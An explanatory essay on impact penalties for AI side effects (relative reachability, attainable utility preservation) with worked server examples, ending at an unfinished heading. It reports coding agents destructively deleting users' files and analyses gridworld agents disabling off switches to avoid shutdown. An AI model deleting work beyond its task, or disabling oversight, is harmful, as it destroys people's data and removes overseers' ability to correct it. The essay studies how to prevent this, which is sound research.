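# What side-effect penalties require of an agent, and what language model agents can supply

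## Side-effect penalties and agents that act through tools

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change to the world that an agent's task did not require and its user did not ask for. For example, a robot might knock over a vase while crossing a room, or a program might delete a folder of photographs while removing a computer virus. Much of the work on preventing side effects comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Much of that work uses an impact penalty, a quantity that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward and that grows with how much the agent has changed the world.

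The two best-known penalties of this kind come from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). The first penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The second, called attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. The experiments in both papers use gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which the agent moves one square at a time.

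Many of today's agents are language models that run shell commands, edit files, query databases and send email, and they cause side effects too. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how Claude, Anthropic's model, had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Claude's task was to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by such agents by evaluating finished agents in risky situations. The penalties from reinforcement learning are meant to act earlier, when the agent chooses an action, and they need more information.

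### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna and colleagues begin with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the agents follow only their rewards, both do something irreversible. The designer wants an agent that breaks the eggs, since the task requires it, but goes around the vase, since that route still reaches B and takes only a little longer.

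So irreversibility alone isn't enough to identify a side effect. A hard rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop the agent from breaking the vase, but it would also stop it from making the omelette, however large the reward.

A designer could write a separate penalty for each bad outcome, such as ten points for breaking a vase and ten for scratching a table. Krakovna and colleagues accept that such penalties can be good enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments. They doubt that the approach scales, because each new environment contains new things the agent could break, and someone has to think of them all.

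*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the task. Designers are fairly good at specifying the task part, since the task is the reason they built the agent. They leave gaps in the part about the surroundings because it has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task. The paper connects this difficulty with the frame problem of classical AI, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

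An impact penalty is a rough stand-in for that second part of the reward. It relies on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so disturbing those surroundings is usually a loss. The assumption fits a well-kept customer database well and a folder of abandoned drafts less well, but an agent with a penalty would be reluctant to clear out either.

### States, actions and values

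Both groups define the penalties in a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for taking an action in a state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant about the past. In the vase example, the state would be the agent's position and the vase's condition. Both groups also assume the agent has a no-op, an action that does nothing for one step.

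The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally from then on. Suppose reaching B gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the path through the vase takes four steps, the first of which breaks it, and the detour takes six. Stepping into the vase then has a Q-value of 0.9³, or 0.729, and starting the detour has a Q-value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. An agent without a penalty breaks the vase because the Q-value of doing so is higher by about 0.139.

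In a Markov decision process, the agent receives the state at every step. This is a reasonable assumption in a gridworld, where the whole room fits in a small table. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, each action still changes the state, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. Two quite different states can produce the same observation, so the agent has to choose its actions based on everything it has observed and done so far.

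*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the partially observable version to describe language models that learn to act over many steps. It contrasts this with the older practice of training a model on people's preferences between responses. In that setting, the only state is the prompt and the episode ends as soon as the model responds, so the formal description includes nothing that the model could break.

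### The general form of the penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the reward that the agent receives at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The second is the penalty, in which β is a weight and the deviation measure d gives the distance between sₜ₊₁, the state that follows the action, and s′ₜ₊₁, the baseline state that the designer has chosen for comparison.

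Suppose, in the same invented example, that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each produce a deviation of 0.2, that the penalty applies on the agent's first step, and that walking around the vase incurs no penalty. With β at 1, the path through the vase is worth 0.729 − 0.2 = 0.529 and the detour is worth 0.590, so the agent takes the detour. If making the omelette also takes four steps and gives a reward of 1, then breaking the eggs is worth 0.529 too. Making no omelette is worth zero, so the agent breaks the eggs. Any β between roughly 0.7 and 3.6 produces both behaviours the designer wanted.

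The penalty in this calculation is the same for breaking the vase as for breaking the eggs. The two differ only in how much reward the agent gives up by leaving the object unbroken. The calculation therefore treats a side effect as necessary for the task if avoiding it would mean giving up a lot of reward, which is not quite the same thing. If someone blocks the detour, the agent with β at 1 walks through the vase, though the owner might well have preferred the agent to stop and ask.

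Penalties on lost options bear on correcting and shutting down agents. Turner and colleagues argue that a designer who repairs a faulty reward function is too late if the agent has already destroyed what the correct function required, and the penalty is meant to keep such mistakes correctable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) places these methods alongside work on corrigibility, which is intended to preserve people's ability to intervene. In line with that goal, Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to cause it.

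### One turn of a tool-using agent

A language model produces text, so by itself it can only describe deleting a file. *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation, explains how the text leads to an action. The developer first gives the model a schema for each tool, which specifies its name, purpose and input format. The model reads the schemas along with the user's request. When it needs a tool, it produces a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as a delete command and a file path. Software outside the model then runs the operation. This is usually the developer's application, but Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search. The output is added to the end of the conversation, and the model reads the conversation again and either requests another tool or finishes.

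The model never receives the code behind the tool. It gets the schema beforehand and the result afterwards.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle and counts irreversible chains of tool calls among the cycle's failure modes. Zhang and colleagues point out that some tool calls gather information and others modify the environment. Searching a mailbox gathers information and sending an email from it modifies the environment, but the two look much alike in the conversation, since each is a short request followed by a short result.

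The *context* is the text the model sees: instructions, schemas, messages and the results of earlier tool calls. The *world* is everything the calls can affect, including files, databases, other people's inboxes and the people who read them. The agent does not see most of the world.

Test environments for these agents include this separation in their definitions. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, the state is the contents of several databases, which the agent can read or write only through tool calls. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) moves the setting to a bank, where the agent must likewise infer the state from tool outputs and from what the customer says. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), built around customer-record software, the agent receives the dialogue, the tool results, its instructions and the tool schemas, but not the raw records or the checks that decide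 at the end whether it succeeded.

Real workplaces are larger. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent working in a company's digital workspace, whose state may include millions of files and documents, along with service configurations and system logs. Writing all of it into a model's context is generally infeasible, partly because of its size and partly because of access restrictions. After an action, the agent receives an updated record, a success message or an error.

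In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and the story rests on the developer's account as relayed by TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a pointer to a distant folder look like an ordinary folder. The agent mistook the junctions for real folders and followed them into the working files. The same delete command can therefore clear some test data or destroy a project, depending on where the junctions lead.

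Deletions also differ in how much can be recovered. Baude's files were recovered through Dropbox. The developer's project lost its version history as well as its files, because the damage extended to the database where Git, the version-control program, keeps old copies.

### What the formula needs

Two reviews break down what is needed to compute a side-effect penalty. Lindner and colleagues divide the penalty into a baseline, a deviation measure and a scale. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists a default world for comparison, a measure of impact and a model that predicts what an action will do. The lists overlap on the first two items. Merging them, and separating the deviation measure into what it describes and what it values, gives five inputs: a state representation, a baseline, a prediction of both futures (under the baseline and after the action), a source of value and a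 weight.

The deviation measure compares two states, so it needs a *state representation*, a description of the world in which to compare them. The description cannot include everything, because at the level of atoms, as Naiff and Goel note, any action changes an enormous number of things, nearly all of them insignificant. But the agent incurs no penalty for changing whatever the description leaves out. If the description lists the names of files but not their contents, overwriting a thesis with a blank page produces no measured deviation.

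The *baseline* is the state that the designer treats as having no impact. It might be the world as it was when the agent started, or the world as it would have been without some or all of the agent's actions. The choice matters because the penalty applies to any departure from the baseline, including the changes the task was meant to produce.

Most baselines describe something that did not happen, so the agent must predict what would follow from doing nothing. To use the penalty in choosing an action, it must also predict what would follow from that action. Predicting one step ahead is often not enough. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact immediately afterwards but breaks two steps later, when it reaches the end of the belt. Similarly, a tool call that schedules a deletion for midnight deletes nothing until then. There are also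 limits to how far ahead the agent should look, since lifting a finger may eventually change the weather. Naiff and Goel conclude that a sensible measure should count only effects that the agent can to some extent predict.

With both futures in hand, it remains to say how much the difference between them matters. Physical size is a poor guide. Naiff and Goel repeat an older thought experiment about an AI whose actions tip the Earth very slightly off balance, so that over a billion years the planets' orbits shift. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. The measure needs a *source of value*, and Krakovna and colleagues give a general formula with a slot for one:

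d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) )

Each x is one source of value, and Vₓ(s) is how much of that value is available from state s. The formula takes the value available from the baseline, subtracts the value available from the actual state, applies a function f to the difference, and adds up the results with weights wₓ. The function f determines whether the agent is penalized only for losses or for gains as well. In relative reachability, every state is a source of value, and V is how easily the agent could still reach it. In AUP, the sources are auxiliary reward functions, goals the agent has not been told to pursue, and V is how well it could pursue them.

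The last part is the *weight*, written β in the formula above and λ in other papers. It sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation, and the rest of the formula doesn't determine its value. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 in each gridworld and kept the one that led to the best score on a performance measure that the agent never received. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as the designer's belief about how badly the reward function may fail to capture what the designer wanted. To set it cautiously, they suggest beginning with a heavy penalty, under which the agent may do nothing useful, and reducing it until the agent starts to get its work done.

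## How relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are calculated

Suppose an agent works on a server that holds a cache and a project. The cache contains temporary files that the agent can rebuild at any time, but the project is somebody's work and has no backup. The server has four possible states: both items, project only, cache only and neither. In one step the agent can delete either item, rebuild the cache or do nothing, and nothing on the server changes by itself. The baseline is the state after a no-op, which here is the starting state with both items.

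Deleting the project should produce a large deviation and deleting the cache a small one. Relative reachability and AUP both give this result. Unreachability, an older and simpler measure, does too, but it fails in a slightly harder case.

### Reachability and unreachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᵣᴺ ]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. E is the expected value, since N may depend on chance. The discount factor γᵣ applies only to reachability and can differ from the one for the task reward. The formula uses the best policy for getting to y, whatever the agent's task is. If γᵣ is 0.9, a state that the best policy always reaches in three steps has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.729. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability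 of 0, and every state has a reachability of 1 from itself.

Setting γᵣ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is the probability that the best policy ever arrives, however long it takes. If the project had a backup that worked four times in five and failed for good otherwise, the agent could get the project back after a deletion with an undiscounted reachability of 0.8. On the server as described, chance plays no part, so every entry is 1 or 0:

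| From | To both | To project only | To cache only | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Project only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cache only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the actual state s back to the baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

Without discounting, deleting the cache gives a deviation of 0 because the agent can return to the state with both items, while deleting the project gives a deviation of 1. With γᵣ = 0.9, deleting the cache gives 0.1 because returning takes one step, and deleting the project still gives 1.

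Any irreversible change gives unreachability its maximum value of 1. If the server held a hundred projects, deleting one would therefore give the same deviation as deleting all of them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, illustrate this with the task of making an omelette, where a reward for reversibility is the same whether the agent breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire. Once the task requires one irreversible action, further irreversible actions add no penalty.

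### The Box environment

Krakovna and colleagues tested this weakness in a gridworld called Box, where the agent has to push a box out of the way to reach its goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays permanently. It can also take a slightly longer route and push the box to the right, where it can still move it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, so without a penalty it takes the short route.

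Neither push lets the agent restore the starting state exactly. If the agent pushes the box right, it can later push the box back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes, so the penalty can't affect the choice between them.

The researchers scored each agent from 0, for putting the box in the corner, to 1, for taking the safe route efficiently, and averaged the scores over 20 random seeds. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with relative reachability or the AUP measure scored close to 1 with every baseline. The unreachability penalty failed here because of its deviation measure, so a better baseline could not have helped.

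In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna argued that this problem is important because it shows that irreversibility comes in degrees, though she granted that one could call it an artifact of a toy environment. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom of movement, while a box in a corner has lost all of it. A measure can capture this difference only by counting how many states the agent can still reach.

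### Relative reachability

Relative reachability does that counting. It compares the reachability of every state from the baseline with its reachability from the actual state, and averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and x stands for each state in turn. The max sets any gain in reachability to zero, so a gain for one state cannot cancel a loss for another.

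On the server, the agent can reach all four states from the baseline state. If it deletes the project, it can no longer reach the two states that contain the project, so the undiscounted deviation is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If it deletes the cache, it can still reach all four states, so the deviation is 0.

Discounting adds a small penalty for losing the cache. With γᵣ at 0.9, the agent is one step instead of zero from having both items, and two steps instead of one from having only the cache. Reachability of those states falls by 0.1 and 0.09, which averages to 0.0475 over all four states. The penalty for losing the project is 0.475. A designer who cares only about permanent damage can leave out the discount, which also penalizes delays.

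The measure gives larger losses higher scores, which unreachability does not, but the scores soon level off. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases and find that breaking one gives an undiscounted deviation of 0.5. By the same formula, breaking both gives 0.75. In general, permanently destroying k independent objects gives 1 − 0.5ᵏ, because each loss halves the number of combinations that remain reachable. Deleting one project out of a hundred therefore gives 0.5, and deleting all hundred gives just under 1. Deleting 48,218 independent files would score less than 1 percent higher than deleting seven, so the measure barely distinguishes a bad accident from a catastrophe.

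Two other features of the formula matter outside gridworlds. First, it weights all states equally, so the deviation for deleting the project is 0.5 whether the project is a thesis or a shopping list. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback. Second, discounted reachability counts steps but ignores the time and other resources each one takes. If rebuilding the cache takes one command and a week of computing, it counts as one step unless someone divides the week into smaller steps.

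One reason the loss of reachable states matters, according to the 2020 paper on future tasks, is that the user may later ask for something else in the same environment. The paper's method rewards the agent for remaining able to reach randomly chosen goal states, but only up to the ability it would have had under the baseline. In deterministic environments, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, it reduces to a reward for reversibility.

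### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Turner and colleagues calculate the penalty for taking action a in state s as

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The symbol ∅ is the no-op, and Qᵢ is the Q-value for the i-th auxiliary reward. For each auxiliary goal, the formula compares how well an agent pursuing only that goal could do if it took action a now with how well it could do if it waited one step instead. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so increases and decreases both count.

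The size of this sum depends on units. An auxiliary reward that pays 100 per step leads to the same best behaviour as one that pays 1, but its Q-values are a hundred times larger. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total of the Q-values under the no-op, provided the auxiliary rewards are positive:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The reward that the agent actually maximizes is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

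where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. As an alternative to this SCALE, the designer can divide by the penalty of some mild action.

The server example uses a discount factor of 0.9 and two auxiliary rewards. One gives 1 for each step on which the project exists, and the other gives 1 for each step on which the cache exists. If the agent does nothing, each Q-value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so SCALE is 20.

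If the agent deletes the project, the project reward is 1 for the current step and 0 afterward, so its Q-value drops from 10 to 1. The cache reward's Q-value does not change, so the penalty is 9/20 = 0.45.

If the agent deletes the cache, the cache reward is 1 for the current step and 0 for the next. An agent maximizing this reward would use that next step to rebuild the cache, after which the reward would be 1 per step again. The only loss is the second step's reward, which is discounted to 0.9. The Q-value therefore drops from 10 to 9.1, and the penalty is 0.9/20 = 0.045.

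| Measure | Delete the cache | Delete the project |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |
| AUP, discount 0.9, divided by SCALE | 0.045 | 0.45 |

Suppose the task is to free disk space, for a reward of 1, and either deletion would free enough. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, deleting the cache scores about 0.97 and deleting the project about 0.70, so the agent deletes the cache. But if the cache is too small to help, the agent deletes the project, because doing nothing scores 0. λ would have to be above about 2.2 to prevent the agent from deleting the project.

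SCALE solves the problem of units only for the auxiliary set as a whole. Suppose the cache reward were 100 per step and the project reward were still 1. SCALE would be 1,010, and the penalty would be about 0.089 for deleting the cache and about 0.009 for deleting the project, so deleting the cache would wrongly get the larger penalty. Whoever chooses the auxiliary rewards has to make their sizes comparable or make them reflect how much each thing matters.

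With equal rewards, AUP differs from relative reachability when there are many projects. If the server held a hundred projects, each with its own auxiliary reward, deleting one would give a penalty of 0.009 and deleting all of them in one command would give 0.9. The penalty grows in proportion to the damage, so a catastrophe is penalized much more than an accident, but the penalty for losing a single project is very small.

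### The common form

Both measures fit the general formula that Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure, which has weights wₓ, values Vₓ and a function f. For relative reachability, Vₓ(s) is R(s; x), each weight is 1/|S|, and f(d) is max(d, 0). For AUP, Vₓ(s) is the maximum discounted auxiliary reward an agent could collect from s, each weight is 1 divided by the number of auxiliary rewards, and f(d) is |d|.

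This version of AUP, from Krakovna and colleagues, differs slightly from Turner and colleagues' original. It compares the values of the states that follow the two actions, whereas the original compares the actions' Q-values and divides by SCALE. In the server example, deleting the project changes the relevant state value from 10 to 0 but the Q-value from 10 to 1, because the Q-value includes the current step's reward and discounts later rewards.

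Relative reachability is nearly a special case of AUP. If each auxiliary reward gives 1 for reaching one particular state, and the agent can receive it only once per episode, then the attainable reward is the reachability of that state. The choice of f is separate, so one can calculate relative reachability with absolute changes or AUP with losses only, and both groups did so in their experiments.

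### AUP in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small rooms, with at most 20 steps per episode. In Options, which is much like Box, the agent should reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner. In Damage, it should not bump into a person who paces back and forth. In Correction, it should not disable an off switch. Offset and Interference test for unwanted behavior that a penalty can cause, such as undoing a rescue after collecting the reward for it. This behavior depends mainly on the baseline. The researchers gave each agent 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect, but they did not include the deduction in the reward the agent received.

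For each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, each assigning every state of the room a number between 0 and 1. None was written specifically about crates or people. The simplest version of the agent, which the paper calls Model-free AUP, learned the Q-values from experience and compared each action with one step of doing nothing. Another version, called AUP, used the same learned Q-values but also had a perfect model of the room, which it used to look nine steps ahead.

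| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Relative reachability failed Offset because its baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) infers from the other variants' results that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized absolute changes. If he is right, the table is evidence for AUP's other design choices more than for replacing states with reward functions.

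Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough. They take this as support for the idea that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. If random goals were unrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number before getting one that resembled "don't cause side effects".

In the server example, a random reward function assigns a random reward to each of the four states. Half the time, the state with the highest reward contains the project, and deleting the project then lowers the Q-value for that function. With five such functions, the chance that this happens for at least one is 31 in 32. No one has to mention the project when choosing the rewards, but someone has to include it when listing the states. The same reward functions would be just as sensitive to any other detail on that list.

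The discount factor and λ each caused failures when set too low or too high. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary Q-values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so merely moving was heavily penalized. The best value in Options was about 0.996, and closer to 1 the Q-values took too long to learn. With a small λ, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner. With λ above 1, it never finished an episode by reaching the goal, because ending the episode ends all the auxiliary goals too. Every Q-value then falls to 0, the penalty equals SCALE, and the reward for finishing becomes 1 − λ. The threshold was therefore the same in rooms with quite different contents and with auxiliary rewards that nobody had chosen, which helps a designer who has to set λ in advance. The same threshold wouldn't apply on a server where work continues after the task is done.

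### What the experimenters had

The formulas are short because they assume that many quantities are already known. Relative reachability requires a list of all possible states, the reachability of each from every other, and a baseline state. AUP requires a set of auxiliary rewards and, for each one, the Q-values of the proposed action and the no-op, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* identifies the need for these optimal Q-values as one of AUP's main limitations.

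In their gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues built the reachability table from the agent's own experience. The table started with every state reachable only from itself. Whenever the agent moved between states, the program looked for pairs of states that the new step connected and updated the shortest path between them. This method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It can also overestimate how irreversible an action is, because it doesn't count repairs the agent hasn't tried. On the server, an agent that had never rebuilt the cache would treat deleting it as irreversible.

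The researchers calculated the baseline with a perfect simulator, which gave the exact outcome of doing nothing. They left calculating it without a simulator to future work. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It took fewer and fewer random actions over the first 9,000 and none over the last 1,000.

Turner and colleagues' agents trained for 6,000 episodes and acted entirely at random for the first 4,000. Every step updated all 30 auxiliary Q-functions as well as the one that guided the agent's behaviour, so the auxiliary goals needed no separate training runs. But learning them required the agent to try nearly everything, including pushing the crate into the corner and colliding with the person. This does no lasting harm in a gridworld, because the room resets after every episode. A live server has no such reset, so an agent that deleted the project while exploring could not undo the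 damage by starting a new episode.

Exact reachability requires a value for every pair of states, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. A server with 20 files, each either present or absent, has about a million states and 1.1 trillion pairs. Turner and colleagues argue that AUP should scale better because it needs only one Q-function per auxiliary reward. With 30 rewards and 21 actions (deleting any one file or doing nothing), a full table would have about 660 million entries. That is far fewer than 1.1 trillion, but the table still doubles with each added file, or more than doubles if the file adds an action. Avoiding this growth requires estimating the Q-values without a table, as later work did in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world.

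Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is not tractable beyond gridworlds, and they propose calculating it over a representative sample of states. Their appendix also defines a version of reachability that gives the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. Both proposals would reduce the computation, but someone would have to decide which states are representative or what counts as similar.

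### Off switches and the penalty on gains

In its original form, relative reachability penalizes only losses. AUP also penalizes gains, even in the agent's ability to do what people want. Turner and colleagues justify this with the case of an agent that expects to be switched off unless it acts. Hiding or disabling the switch would increase its ability to pursue nearly every goal compared with doing nothing, because an agent that is off can't pursue anything. If only losses were penalized, the agent would incur no penalty for disabling the switch.

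Krakovna and colleagues tested this case in a gridworld from Turner and colleagues, where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. The inaction baseline compares the actual state with the one that would exist had the agent never acted. With this baseline, as expected, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or AUP penalized only losses, and left it alone when either measure penalized absolute changes.

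In Turner and colleagues' Correction test, the switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within the first two steps. The agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and does not finish the task. The version of AUP that penalized only losses failed, again as expected. Model-free AUP also failed, even though it penalized gains.

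The flaw in this penalty was that it measured effects only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every step on which the agent is still on. At a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent disables the switch at once, it gets the full 250. If it does nothing for one step, an agent maximizing this reward could still disable the switch on the next step, so the no-op has nearly the same Q-value. They calculate a penalty of 1, whereas comparing the action with actual shutdown would give 250. Dividing the penalty of 1 by SCALE gives about 0.004, far too little to outweigh a task reward of 1.

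The full AUP agent passed because it used its model to simulate both courses of action for several steps, doing nothing after the first step. The agent was still on in one simulated future and off in the other, so the penalty was large. Protecting the switch therefore required both a penalty on gains and a prediction that doing nothing would lead to shutdown.

The evidence for absolute changes is consistent but narrow. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarizes both papers, reports that the two groups implemented their comparisons separately and got similar results, except on the off switch with the starting state as the baseline. There, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The pattern also depends on what "off" means in the simulation. Krakovna and colleagues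 note that it does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent stays stuck in place and the episode continues.

A drawback of penalizing gains is that the agent is also penalized for repairs. Suppose the server's cache is already missing when the agent arrives. The Q-value for the cache reward is 9 if the agent rebuilds the cache at once and 8.1 if it waits a step first. The difference is 0.9 and SCALE is now 18.1, so the penalty is just under 0.05, slightly more than the penalty for deleting the cache. If only losses were penalized, the repair would carry no penalty.

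Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent running a chemical plant that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. The agent should do it, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Many tasks people give agents, such as repairing a program or restoring access to an account, increase what someone can do afterwards. If the task reward covers the improvement, the agent may make it anyway, but it has little reason to make improvements nobody requested. Some users would consider this restraint a benefit.

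There is also a theoretical argument against the absolute value. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that starts with only a guess at the correct reward function and learns the real one from its designer later. If the designer has a fixed probability p of revealing it at each step, they prove that the agent does best by maximizing

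expected reward − p/(1 − p) · (value attainable from the baseline − value attainable from the actual state)

Both values are averages over the reward functions that might turn out to be correct. The formula is similar to AUP but has no absolute value, so when the agent's actions increase what it could achieve later, the expression in brackets becomes negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. Under this formula, the agent that repairs the cache should receive a small reward for the repair.

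The proof assumes, however, that the designer reveals the correct reward at a time that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. An agent that can disable its off switch or move out of its designer's reach violates that assumption. The paper warns that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it. Whether to penalize gains therefore depends on which mistake the designer fears more. If the agent can't affect its own oversight, the absolute value adds no safety and makes the agent less willing to make repairs. For an agent that can, the absolute value guards against a danger the proof leaves out, but it does so by penalizing every increase in ability, including those unrelated to the off switch.

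## What counts as the state of the world for a tool-using agent

Relative reachability counts states, so its result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose a folder holds ten files that nobody can recover once deleted, and an agent deletes three. The designer could describe the folder with ten yes-or-no facts, one per file, or with just the number of files left.

The ten facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and the agent can reach all of them from the full folder. After deleting three files, it can reach only the 2⁷ = 128 states in which those three are missing, so the undiscounted deviation is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If the state records only the number of files, there are eleven states, from zero files to ten. With seven files left, the agent can still reach eight of them, so the deviation is 3/11, or about 0.27. If the designer records only whether the folder is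 empty, the deviation from deleting three files is zero.

| Files deleted | Ten yes-or-no facts | One count | Empty or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Three | 0.875 | 0.27 | 0 |
| All ten | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for a job that requires deleting three files, and the penalty weight is 1. It would do the job if the count describes the state, but refuse if the ten facts do. The best description depends on what the files are. If they are ten different photographs, each deletion is a separate loss. If they are unused gift codes of equal value, they are interchangeable, so a count describes them well. If they are copies of one photograph, it mostly matters whether any copy is left.

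AUP is less sensitive to this choice. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one auxiliary reward per file, deleting three files gives a penalty of 0.27. The penalty is also 0.27 with a single reward of 1 per step for each remaining file. But it is 0 with a reward for having at least one file, so the designer faces much the same decision when choosing the rewards.

### Timestamps, logs and other fine detail

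Describing everything can make even a search count as an irreversible change. Suppose the server also keeps a permanent log that shows whether anyone has ever searched the folder. Including this yes-or-no fact in the description doubles the number of states. The first search rules out the half in which nobody has searched, so it gives a deviation of 0.5, the same as deleting a file. If the log stores the time of each search, every later search is another irreversible change.

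Armstrong and Levinstein recognized this problem in a 2017 proposal, which Lindner and colleagues review. They wanted the penalty to use features that mean something to people, and they warned against features that are too fine-grained. For example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop would do better with broad totals than with a separate model of each potential customer.

Describing the state in too much detail tends to produce an agent that does nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain that where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost any action leads to a state quite unlike the baseline. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one lets it act but also lets real damage through, because the measure does not distinguish damage from noise. They consider this especially harmful when the environment is sensitive to typical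 actions, the ones an agent needs for many tasks. Reading a file and searching a folder are typical actions for a tool-using agent, and on many systems both leave a log entry or a new access time.

Coarser features help only partly. Lindner and colleagues point out that the underlying environment is still chaotic, and some of that chaos shows up in coarse features such as the weather. They also expect that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features, in which case the designer would no longer control the level of detail. This second problem is smaller if software outside the model calculates the penalty, because the designer can then fix the description in advance.

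A designer also cannot leave all logs out of the state description, because some logs exist so that an auditor can see who did what, and deleting one of those is serious damage. If the description recorded only whether old lines were still present, the penalty would apply to removing a line but not to adding one, which nearly every action does. But the designer has to think of this for logs, and then of something else for timestamps, caches and version numbers.

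### What software can record

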